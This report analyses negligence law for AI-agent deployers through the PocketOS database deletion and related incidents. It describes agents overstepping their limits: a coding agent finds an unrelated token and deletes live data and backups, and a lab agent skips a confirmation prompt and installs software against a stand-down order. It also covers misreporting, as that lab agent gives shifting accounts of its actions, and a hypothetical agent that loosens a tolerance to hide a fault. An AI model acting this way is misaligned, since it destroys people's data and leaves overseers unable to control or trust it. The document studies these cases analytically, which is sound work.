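# Whether an AI agent's understanding of its mistake after the event should raise the deployer's standard of care

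## An agent that explained its own mistake, and the legal question it raises

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage files, and sometimes an agent destroys something it should have left alone. The agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so a victim has to seek compensation from the people and companies behind it. These include the deployer, which put the agent to work and decided what it could access, and the developer, which trained the underlying model or built the agent product around it. Whether either must pay usually depends on how careful it was. Unlike earlier machines, an agent can often state correctly, when asked after the event, which rule it broke or what made the act dangerous.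 This raises the question of whether the deployer should have made use of that ability before the agent acted.

### The deletion at PocketOS

The best-known example dates from 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for rental firms, most of them car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

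The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system where programmers try out changes before customers see them. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a key that one program uses to access another over the internet, and the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he had no idea it could do more. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which Railway's system ran immediately without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the business's live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups,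 which Railway kept on the volume itself.

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on how the deletion happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the company, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used an old access point that deleted immediately, whereas a user who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The two accounts differ on the token. Crane complains that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab describes four levels of access, of which this token had the widest, and concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. The difference matters for blame because a deployer that could have issued a narrower token is in a worse position than one that could not. It is also unclear how closely anyone was watching. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the English accountancy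 body ICAEW, says Crane was monitoring the agent as it deleted the data and could not stop it, but Crane's own post does not mention this.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. In the post, the 30 hours is the time Crane had waited for an answer, not the length of an outage, as some later reports have it. His customers were by then working again from the old backup. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that Railway attributed much of the delay to a support engineer's belief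 that someone was already handling the request.

Published accounts conflict on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Crane's post describes three months of lost reservations and "significant data gaps". A few days later, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had recovered the database from separate disaster backups and that the customer had all its data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report, Leib (2026) writes that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) puts it at about an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and reproduces a message in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. However, as late as 4 May, Chandler wrote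 that the database had been restored from the three-month-old backup, though the same article quotes Railway's statement that it had restored the data. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which has an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss".

The accounts conflict mostly because of timing. Crane posted before Railway recovered the data, and the reports of lasting loss repeat what was true when he posted. Since Crane later confirmed the recovery, it is more likely that the data came back and that the harm was a weekend of lost working time, delayed or turned-away drivers, and a lot of retyping.

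After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In a reply that ended "I violated every principle I was given," the agent cited an instruction never to guess and admitted that it had guessed. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation on the point. It also quoted a rule from its standing instructions against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. It added that deleting a database volume was far worse than any of those commands, that Crane had never asked for a deletion, and that it should have asked him first or found a harmless fix.

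Crane notes that the rules in the reply match both Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. The quoted rule literally covers git commands, whereas the agent's act was a call to a hosting company, but the reply applies the rule according to its evident purpose, much as a sensible engineer would. Journalists called the text a confession, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warned against reading it as a sign of real understanding. Still, its description of the error fits what Crane and Railway each report. The reply is an example of what this report calls *post-hoc understanding*, an agent's correct statement, made after it acted, of what was wrong or dangerous in its act. The term implies nothing about what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

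Fortune (2025) reported a similar case that predated PocketOS. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. When the engineer questioned it afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller loss, which the agent attributed in a message to its own carelessness.

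### Who could sue whom

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, lists Anthropic and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It also lists PocketOS among the harmed parties, along with its customers and the car rental industry. Railway supplied the storage that the agent destroyed and the access point it used to do so, but not the agent or the model.

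The most direct claim would be by the rental firms against PocketOS. They pay it a subscription, so a court would start with the contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, publishes non-binding statements on how English private law applies to new technology. In its draft statement on AI harms, as the law firm HSF Kramer summarises it, the Taskforce likewise expected the chain of contracts between suppliers and users to govern many commercial disputes, and thought that cases needing a separate negligence analysis might be rare. Those cases would arise where no contract links the two sides. A driver who lost a booking has no contract with PocketOS, and a rental firm probably has none with Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway.

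PocketOS could also sue any of its three suppliers, and the question of how careful a deployer ought to be would come up there too. English courts reduce the damages of a claimant whose own fault contributed to the harm, a doctrine known as contributory negligence. In its final statement of July 2026, the Taskforce saw no reason why the doctrine should not apply to AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, one of the Taskforce's examples is a user who fails to step in when errors first emerge.

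American lawyers disagree about who the most likely defendant is. David Partida, a New York litigator, opens *AI and the Law*, a series from his firm Wilk Auslander, with the PocketOS deletion. He observes that courts deciding who is responsible for an AI system's acts have so far placed responsibility on the company that deployed it. The experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* think the most obvious defendant is the company that created the agent, followed by the deployer. They seem to have in mind a different situation, where an agent breaks into a stranger's systems and the developer may well be the most visible party. They also expect defendants to blame one another, as a shop sued over a faulty product blames the manufacturer.

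Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel, but press reports from the next two months mention no lawsuit. In a separate case, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been sued over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What a claimant in negligence has to prove

Under the law of negligence, a person who carelessly harms another must pay for the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence law to AI failures. The claimant must establish all four elements of negligence.

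- *Duty.* The defendant owed the claimant a legal duty to take care.
- *Breach.* The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is usually the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances.
- *Causation.* The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and nothing intervened to break the link between them. Harm of that kind must also have been foreseeable.
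- *Damage.* The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The agent's explanation bears on the element of breach. If PocketOS was in breach, it was because of something its people did or failed to do before the nine seconds began. They left a powerful token where the agent could find it, relied on backups stored beside the data, and let the agent run a deletion that no human had approved. The Taskforce takes a similar view of false statements by chatbots. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a court should look at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than at the output itself.

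Under strict liability, by contrast, the claimant need not prove carelessness. The maker of a defective product, for example, can owe compensation for an injury no matter how careful the maker was. Where such a rule applies, the claimant can win even if the deployer's standard of care stays the same.

A negligence claim in a case like PocketOS faces a serious obstacle, because courts protect people much more readily against bodily injury and property damage than against purely financial loss, such as a day's missed trade or wages spent re-entering bookings. HSF Kramer explains that under English law, a claimant with such a loss needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which one side has assumed a responsibility to the other. American courts have their own economic loss rule, whose scope varies from state to state.

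No one was injured, and no physical property was damaged. A rental firm might argue that its deleted records were damaged property, but that argument is much weaker once the records have been restored. The remaining harm is financial loss. The rental firms have a fair case that PocketOS assumed a responsibility to them, because it ran their reservations for a fee and had done so for some of them for over five years. They have very little case against Anthropic, which may never have heard of them. A court could therefore dismiss a negligence claim because no duty of care was owed, without considering how careful anyone had been.

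The standard of care still matters, for two reasons. First, it can apply through a contract. HSF Kramer notes that professionals' contracts usually contain a term, written or implied, that they will use reasonable skill and care, and a customer suing on such a term has to show much the same thing as a claimant in negligence. Second, agents have access to more than bookings, and some of their mistakes could cause physical harm. If an agent with an equally powerful token had switched off the refrigeration in a hospital pharmacy, and a patient had fallen ill from a spoiled drug, the deployer would find it hard to deny that it owed a duty of care. The parties would argue over whether it had breached that duty, and the patient's lawyers would put the agent's explanation before the court.

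### The argument from the agent's explanation

Those lawyers would find some encouragement in the Taskforce's final statement. It considers developers and deployers highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and it adds, in the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, that much will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations and on how far people supervised it, or should have. An agent that can explain its mistake has, on the face of it, a capability that someone could have used. Spelled out, the argument runs:

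1. After the harm, the agent correctly said what was wrong with its act.
2. So it could have recognised this before acting.
3. The deployer knew, or should have known, that it could.
4. The deployer could have used that ability at a cost below the expected harm averted.
5. Whoever omits such a precaution falls short of reasonable care.

If all five hold, a deployer that let the agent act without drawing on the ability was in breach.

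The appeal of this is easiest to see from the position of a rental firm whose bookings an agent has deleted. The owner learns that the agent could explain in a few lines why it should have left the bookings alone, and that nobody had arranged for it to do so before it deleted them.

The argument moves from post-hoc understanding in the first premise to *prior recognition* in the second. Prior recognition means that an agent identifies the same hazard before it acts, using the information it has at that moment. At PocketOS, the agent had a rule against destructive commands in its instructions from the start, and it knew that nobody had requested a deletion. Other information, such as the Railway documentation, was available, but the agent had not opened it.

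The third premise moves from the machine to the company. In law, "should have known" refers to *constructive knowledge*, which means that people are treated as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known. A claimant would try to prove it with test results, logs and reports of earlier incidents. Crane's post lists such incidents. In one, from December 2025, a Cursor user typed an order to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Crane compiled the list after his own loss and does not say how much of it he knew before.

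According to the fourth premise, the deployer omitted a *pre-action check*, a step in which the agent itself, another model or a person reviews a proposed action before it takes effect. In the simplest version, the agent would have had to answer Crane's question before running the command: does this command break any of your rules, and what could it destroy? If the answer revealed a problem, the command would not have run until a human approved it. Such a check costs money, takes time and will sometimes stop safe work. These drawbacks must be weighed against the expected harm averted, which is the reduction in the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under the legal rule in the fifth premise, omitting a worthwhile precaution is a breach.

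With small changes, the argument also applies to the developer. Anysphere and Anthropic can run far more thorough tests of what their systems recognise than a small software company can, and Anysphere could build a single check into Cursor that covers every customer. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation already advertised guardrails able to stop commands that might destroy a live system. In his post, he describes the episode as a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design, and leaves the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later.

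## A higher standard, or the same standard applied to new facts

The claim that a deployer owes more care because its agent can explain its mistakes could mean two things. The first is that courts should hold such deployers to a stricter standard than everyone else. The second is that the standard is still reasonable care, but reasonable care now includes a precaution that was unavailable when no machine could tell a safe command from a dangerous one. The five-step argument supports only the second, because its last premise is the ordinary rule about omitted precautions.

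A court or legislature would have to create a stricter standard, and a deployer could then fall short of it even if it did everything a sensible company would do. If the standard stays the same, the claimant needs evidence rather than new law, and the deployer has a defence whenever the precaution would have cost too much or would not have worked.

### One standard for everyone

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the leading case on the standard of care, the defendant had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that belonged to the plaintiff. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him of the danger. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it." He later cut a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have increased the danger. The stack burst into flames,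 and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages, which it destroyed.

The defendant's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since nobody should be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. The court disagreed, and Chief Justice Tindal said that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He held the defendant to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. Lawyers call this an objective standard because it does not vary with the defendant's own judgment.

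A small company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it did its honest best with a technology it did not understand. The judges also relied on the warnings the farmer had received, and one thought that after five weeks of them the only reason to alter the verdict would be to increase the damages. But nobody suggested that the warnings made the standard stricter. A farmer must be as careful as a prudent person whether or not he has been warned, and a prudent person would take the stack down after a warning.

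American law has the same structure. Its main reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces section 3, which requires "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The factors that matter most under that section are the likelihood of foreseeable harm, its severity, and the burden of preventing it. An agent's ability to recognise a hazard can affect both the likelihood of harm and the burden of preventing it, so it fits within these existing factors.

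### Where courts do ask for more

Some defendants seem to face a higher standard. Open Casebook's *Special and Limited Duties* lists innkeepers, common carriers (businesses that transport the public, such as bus and ferry operators), and professionals such as doctors and lawyers. According to the casebook, carriers and innkeepers face a higher standard because they offer their services to the public as experts. Statutes can also raise the standard.

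None of these categories depends on how good the defendant's equipment is. A ferry company owes its passengers a carrier's duty whether its radar is new or old, and would owe them the same duty if an agent scheduled its maintenance. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly concludes that the duty of deployers in general comes from their relationship with the victim, and that using an AI agent does not in itself raise the standard. Herbosch also argues that a deployer's duty of care should grow as it becomes better able to make an informed decision about relying on the agent. The two claims are consistent if a better-informed deployer must do more to meet the same standard.

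The rule on people with unusual knowledge or skill comes closest to helping the claimant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered it in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015). Dale Cavallino had driven semi-trailer trucks for 31 years when his 65-foot truck collided with a car turning left at an intersection. Expert witnesses told the jury what truck drivers learn in training, including that an empty trailer takes longer to stop and that a driver should cut speed by a third on wet pavement. The trial judge told the jury to compare Cavallino with a reasonable truck driver. The jury found him 65 percent at fault and assessed the other driver's damages at almost $1.1 million. Cavallino objected that the judge had held him to a heightened standard.

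He lost. The court held that people with special knowledge must use it, and that doing so is simply ordinary care. It quoted section 12 of the *Restatement*, under which superior skills or knowledge "are circumstances to be taken into account", and the official comment, which adds that they do not create a standard above reasonable care. The court took the same view of people who practise a profession or trade. Open Casebook and the court use different words for much the same practice. A surgeon must do more for an injured person than a passer-by must, which can be called either a higher standard or the ordinary standard applied to someone who knows surgery.

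Wording can still affect a verdict. Wisconsin's court of appeals had worried that jurors might think the instruction held truckers to a higher standard than other drivers, and the *Restatement*'s notes acknowledge that the distinction is hard to explain to a jury. Jurors who hear that a company must meet a higher standard because its AI "understood" may never ask whether a check would have prevented the harm.

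Some academics do defend a real departure from the objective standard. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) propose replacing the reasonable person with the "reasonable you", a standard that courts would tailor to each defendant's skill and riskiness using large data sets. They accept that tailored standards are the exception in present law. A claimant who asks a court to hold deployers of capable agents to a stricter standard is therefore asking for a change in the law, whereas section 12 already allows the argument that the deployer had unusual knowledge and should have used it.

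### The deployer's skill or the deployer's equipment

Section 12 applies to the actor's skills and knowledge, and in a negligence claim the actor is the deployer. Is an agent's ability to recognise that it has broken a rule a skill of the deployer, like Cavallino's training, or a feature of the deployer's equipment, like the brakes on his trailer?

It is better to treat an agent's ability to recognise its mistakes as the deployer's equipment than as the deployer's skill. A driver uses skill directly, while a deployer can only arrange for the agent to review a command and for the result to affect what happens. A company may also run an agent for months without finding out what it can recognise, and it would be strange to call that ability the company's skill. Treating what the agent recognises as the deployer's knowledge would require a rule of imputation, which is a separate question.

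The features of equipment are still among the circumstances. If a truck driver switches off a working collision alarm and then hits someone, switching it off counts against the driver, even though the driver could not have detected the obstacle unaided. What people know about their equipment also counts as their own knowledge. LexPlug's *Hill v. Sparks* summarises a 1976 Missouri case in which an experienced operator, Wayne Sparks, was teaching his sister on rough ground to use an earth-moving machine known to be extremely bouncy. The court held that someone with superior knowledge of a danger of operating a machine has a duty to warn people who lack that knowledge. Similarly, a deployer that has seen its agent break a rule and then describe the breach accurately has learned that the agent breaks rules it can state. This is the deployer's own knowledge about a machine, so it does not need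 to be imputed.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest a more general way to use an AI system's abilities as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat the system's capacity for prediction as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, without granting it legal personhood. Safety architecture suits a claim against a deployer because people decide what goes into it. If a deployer could have switched on an approval step and did not, the omission is evidence of how much care the deployer took. The capacity for prediction is a weaker proxy, since it comes largely from the developer's training and the deployer may know little about it.

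### Two deployers and one kind of accident

Suppose two drug wholesalers, Alder and Birch, each let an agent manage their cold rooms, with identical access to the controls. Each agent is told to deal with a nuisance alarm and does so by switching off a refrigeration unit full of insulin. Patients who take insulin from these units fall ill. When Alder's staff ask their agent what went wrong, it correctly replies that the unit was in use and that it had been instructed not to switch off any unit without a pharmacist's approval. Birch's agent can only report that the alarm has stopped. Should Alder have owed more care than Birch?

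The difference between the agents will often not matter. If a reasonable wholesaler would have kept the off switch out of any agent's reach, or had a pharmacist approve every shutdown, both companies were in breach before anyone asked either agent for an explanation. The same reasoning applies to the powerful token and the badly placed backups at PocketOS.

The difference matters where precautions of that kind would have cost too much and the only remaining option was to have the agent review its own command first. Suppose Alder's agent would have recognised the hazard if asked in advance and Birch's would not. Alder then left out a cheap check that would have saved the insulin, but the same check would not have helped Birch. A court applying the same standard to both would therefore find only Alder in breach on this point.

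Raising a deployer's standard of care because its agent understood a mistake afterwards looks like a penalty for buying the better agent. A similar complaint arose in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about hearing loss in the knitting industry. The workers had been exposed to noise between 85 and 90 decibels when an official code of practice set the limit at 90. The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But the managers of two larger firms, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by the start of 1983 that noise below the limit would damage some workers' hearing. According to the court's summary, those two firms were potentially liable from the beginning of 1985, and average employers only from 1990.

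The judge relied on a principle from a 1968 case, that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the standard precautions. He admitted that it was unattractive for firms with safety departments to end up worse off than firms that "wallow in relative ignorance", but thought this inevitable. Lord Mance disagreed because he thought the two firms had discovered nothing new and had only taken published information more seriously than their competitors did. In his view, the judge was blaming them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". He accepted that a firm should do more if its extra diligence had produced relevant new knowledge. A majority did not share his objection, so the judge's decision on the two firms stood.

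If Alder had tested its agent and found that it recognised such hazards when asked, that would be new knowledge, and Alder would owe the extra precaution even on Lord Mance's view. If Alder had merely worried about agents more than its competitors did, Lord Mance would have treated it as an average deployer. The court also gave Courtaulds and Pretty Polly two years to put protection in place after they understood the risk. Adding a check to software should take far less time than protecting a factory workforce, but a deployer that has only just learned what its agent can do would still have some time to add one.

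Birch may also be liable. The two dissenting judges in *Baker*, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have held all the employers to the higher level of protection from the late 1970s, because any employer could have found the information. By the same reasoning, if a reasonable wholesaler would test an agent before giving it control of a cold room, Birch cannot improve its position by not testing.

Birch also chose its agent, and a court can examine that choice. Herbosch considers it generally negligent to choose an agent clearly unsuitable for its purpose, and more diligent to choose one whose workings a supervisor can follow. Ben-Shahar and Porat distinguish skill from riskiness. Under their proposal, drivers with the technical skill to operate a complicated safety device might have to install it when others need not, while drivers with poor eyesight would have to slow down. Alder is like the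 skilled driver and Birch is like the one with poor eyesight, so Birch should have given its agent less access than Alder gave to a better one. By giving it the same access, Birch may have been more careless than Alder.

This reply does not cover every case. Herbosch's concern is explanations that help a person supervise the system, and an agent that explains an accident very well afterwards may offer no such help beforehand. Reasonable care also does not require everyone to buy the best product. If Birch's agent was cheap, common in the trade and had a good record with cold rooms, Birch was not careless in choosing it, and Alder will have to pay its victims while Birch will not have to pay its own.

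That result is easier to accept because Alder, unlike Birch on these facts, could have prevented the harm at little cost. Alder can also avoid liability by running the check. Birch therefore saves at most the price of the check by choosing the weaker agent, and it runs a greater risk of losing its own stock.

The explanation itself contributes little, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose both companies use the same agent, but only Alder's staff ask it what went wrong. Both agents had the same abilities before the accident, so if the companies knew the same amount about them, both companies owed the same care. Alder's victims have an extra piece of evidence, but Birch's victims could get much the same evidence by having an expert test the agent.

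### Whether understanding justifies less supervision

A deployer's lawyers could use the agent's explanation to argue the opposite. How closely a reasonable person supervises a worker depends on how likely the worker is to make a mistake. Few people would call a householder careless for leaving a qualified electrician unsupervised, but it might be careless to leave the same job to a first-week apprentice. The electrician knows the rules, can explain the reasons for them and can predict what a bad connection would do. The lawyers could say that an agent that accurately describes what its rules require and what a command could destroy has shown the same kind of competence, so the deployer was entitled to trust it and the accident was the sort of lapse that any competent worker occasionally has. As Herbosch points out, the law does not expect a diligent doctor to save every patient.

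Supervision can also do harm. Herbosch notes that people are bad at sustaining attention, and that those who must constantly override warnings become less alert to the ones that matter (alert fatigue). Herbosch would therefore slightly relax the standard of care for some deployers, particularly those who oversee repetitive, routine tasks. This concession is based on the limits of human attention, not on the agent's understanding, so it helps a deployer that lacked human approval more than one that lacked an automatic check.

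The argument is strongest before anything has gone wrong. If an agent has worked well for months and gives sensible answers about safety, it is reasonable to supervise it less, partly because of those answers.

However, the comparison with the electrician has a weakness. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that we trust people with authority partly because institutions can make them suffer for abusing it. An electrician who cuts corners may lose a licence or a livelihood, and knows this while doing the work. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but this corrects the problem without deterring the agent, which has no career to protect.

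DeBardeleben also distinguishes predicting consequences from bearing them. Suppose an agent must get a failed physics simulation to finish. It may predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a fault in the simulation's model, and loosen it anyway because the deployment rewards finishing. DeBardeleben concludes that the case for trusting a system must become stronger as the system gains power to change things and as those changes become harder to undo.

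An agent's lack of a career does not settle whether a deployer can rely on it, because people also rely on autopilots, which have no careers either. DeBardeleben raises this objection and partly accepts it. Testing and a record of safe performance under known conditions justify that reliance. A deployer can trust an agent on the same basis, but that means relying on how the agent has behaved, not on how well it talks about its rules.

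After an accident, the comparison with a contractor favours the claimant. Suppose an electrician's wiring burns down a kitchen, and the electrician then explains exactly which regulation the wiring broke and why the regulation exists. No sensible client would supervise the next job less closely. The client would have been more reassured if the electrician had never learned the regulation, because training could fix that. If the electrician knew the rule and broke it anyway, someone else needs to inspect the work. At PocketOS, the agent already had instructions against guessing and against destructive commands, so repeating them would have been a poor safeguard. A deployer that knows its agent can state a rule and still break it is in much the same position as the farmer after five weeks of warnings.

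How much supervision an agent needs depends on when it recognises a hazard and whether it then acts on what it recognises. If it reliably does, the deployer can supervise it less, and asking it to review its actions beforehand adds little. If it recognises the hazard only when something makes it stop and consider the question, that review is the missing precaution, and a deployer that knows this will struggle to justify leaving it out. If it can identify the hazard only once the damage is visible, the review will fail, and the deployer has to restrict the agent's access or have a person approve its actions. The accident is some evidence that the agent does not reliably act on what it recognises. But a correct explanation afterwards does not show whether a review beforehand would have helped.

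## What an explanation given afterwards can and cannot show

The claimant's first premise is that the agent correctly explained, after the harm, what was wrong with its act. But an explanation can contain four kinds of statement, and an agent can get some right and others wrong.

- *A recital of the rule.* The agent repeats an instruction that its act broke.
- *Recognition in hindsight.* The agent identifies the danger with the help of the outcome.
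- *Recognition from the earlier information.* The agent identifies a danger that was already apparent from what it had before it acted.
- *An account of the cause.* The agent states why it acted as it did.

The PocketOS agent's reply contained all four kinds of statement. Its quotation of its instructions was a recital. It also said that the deletion was destructive and that nobody had asked for it, both of which it could recognise from information it had before the deletion. Its remark that it should have checked whether the test and live environments shared the volume was partly hindsight. The agent could have noticed beforehand that it had not checked, but how much this mattered became clear only after the live data was lost. Its statement that it had guessed was an account of the cause.

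Logs can show that the agent looked nothing up, but not that it guessed. Its rules, which Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reproduces, included an order never to guess, so the agent had been given the word before Crane asked for a reason. It could have produced "I guessed" by comparing its actions with those rules, and the reply would have looked the same as a report of how it had actually decided to act.

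### Three accounts of one incident

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case where one agent explained the same events in three different ways. It happened in a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six agents. The main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run commands on the lab's system without any software screening them. An oversight agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

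The lab's principal investigator had shown both agents a software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it, and the investigator agreed to wait. The oversight agent then sent the main agent a message telling it to stand down, which the main agent acknowledged, but no technical control enforced the instruction.

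Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. When he asked for the day's insights, the main agent answered that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent said it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn.

That command stopped at a prompt for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the registry that tracked the lab's 17 original ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine. When a login step failed, it tried to install more software with administrator rights, but the machine blocked the attempt. About twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the investigator noticed and told the agent to stop.

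When the investigator asked the agent why it was installing something he had not approved, it immediately admitted that it had misread "continué" as permission. Some eighteen hours later, it sent the oversight agent an unprompted report saying that the installation had failed because a required program was missing and the agent lacked the administrator rights to add it. The agent presented the lack of rights as a problem for the lab to solve.

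Later still, the investigator took the agent through a structured debrief, and this time it described violating a direct order. It said the thread had made its general instruction to solve problems seem more important than the specific instruction to stand down. It added that it had read "continué" in the way that suited a decision it had already made, and that it should have asked for permission again when it received new information.

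The agent's account of its actions changed with the circumstances. A reader would conclude from the debrief alone that the agent understood its violation very well, and from the eighteen-hour report alone that it had not noticed one. The agent did not simply work out its mistake over time, because it had admitted that it lacked permission before it wrote the technical report.

Cuadros and Maiga therefore treat the debrief as retrospective self-report, a narrative the model generated in response to the investigator's questions and to what had happened since, and not as access to the mechanism that produced the installation. They reconstruct the events from command history, messages and configuration files, and give these records priority wherever the debrief might differ.

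The wording of the debrief supports their caution. The agent began its explanation with "My flawed logic was likely", which is how someone would speculate about another person's motives. It also dated the stand-down order to "earlier that day", then said it had reasoned that the order was based on information "available yesterday".

The paper calls the failure a "directive weighting error", and the agent spoke of "a critical weighting error in my reasoning". This agreement is weak corroboration because one author built the system and took part in the incident, so the phrase could have passed from the human analysis to the agent or from the agent to the analysis.

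Cuadros and Maiga recommend structured questions after an incident, because an unprompted report may repeat whatever framing the agent was using when it went wrong. This is good advice for finding violations, but a structured question can also suggest the answer.

### How the question and the outcome shape the answer

When the investigator questioned the agent on the spot, he told it that he had not approved the installation, so the agent only had to agree. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An agent's admission in reply to an accusation may therefore contain little information that was not already in the accusation.

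In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how informative models' answers to such questions are. They added cues to prompts, such as the user's opinion about a moral dispute or a claim that a professor favoured one answer to an exam question. They ran each prompt ten times with the cue and ten times without it to find out whether the cue changed the model's answer. They then showed the model one of its responses and asked whether it would have answered differently without the cue.

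When asked whether a cue had affected its answer, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered yes in 99 to 100% of cases, whether or not the cue had mattered. Since the cue had mattered in half of the test cases, about half of these yes answers were false. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B made the opposite mistake. Where a cue had changed its answer, it reported this in 19% of the exam questions and practically none of the moral disputes.

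Some models also confess to habits they were never trained to have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four such habits, including inventing citations and promoting itself. It did so on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each habit, while two Qwen models did so at most once per habit. The value of a confession as evidence therefore depends on which model made it.

The questioner's tone matters too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) covers fifteen models and includes trials in which the researchers calmly told a model it had made a choice that it had not made. Models that reliably corrected this false claim still abandoned their real choices under slight social pressure. A business owner who has just lost a database is unlikely to ask calmly, and that pressure may change the agent's explanation.

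DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the researchers left its original reasoning out of the conversation. An investigator should therefore give an agent its full record before questioning it, and be more suspicious of answers given without that record.

Knowing the outcome also distorts explanations. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error known as hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did when judging legal responsibility.

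Nakayashiki's experiment shows that a model can draw the wrong lesson from bad luck. Eleven models read about a run in which an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools, which then failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the failure. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson alongside the tools' full reliability record and chose a tool for the next run. The models chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

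The models varied widely around the average. Six let bad luck affect their next decision, while in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any such effect was small. The wording of the request also mattered. The original instruction told the model that the run had failed and asked for lessons from it. When Nakayashiki used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%. An agent that knows a database is gone may likewise find fault with a decision that was reasonable at the time, especially if the question assumes the decision was wrong.

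Even apt self-criticism may be weak evidence of what a model could have done beforehand. Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45 (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026). The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices.

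DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. This was a fair diagnosis, as the model had usually attributed the teenager's formal prose to an adult. But without added context, it had matched only 23% of the answers correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average stated confidence of 88%. This shows that a model can make an error most of the time and still describe it well once it knows the right answer, though three short texts cannot establish how common that is.

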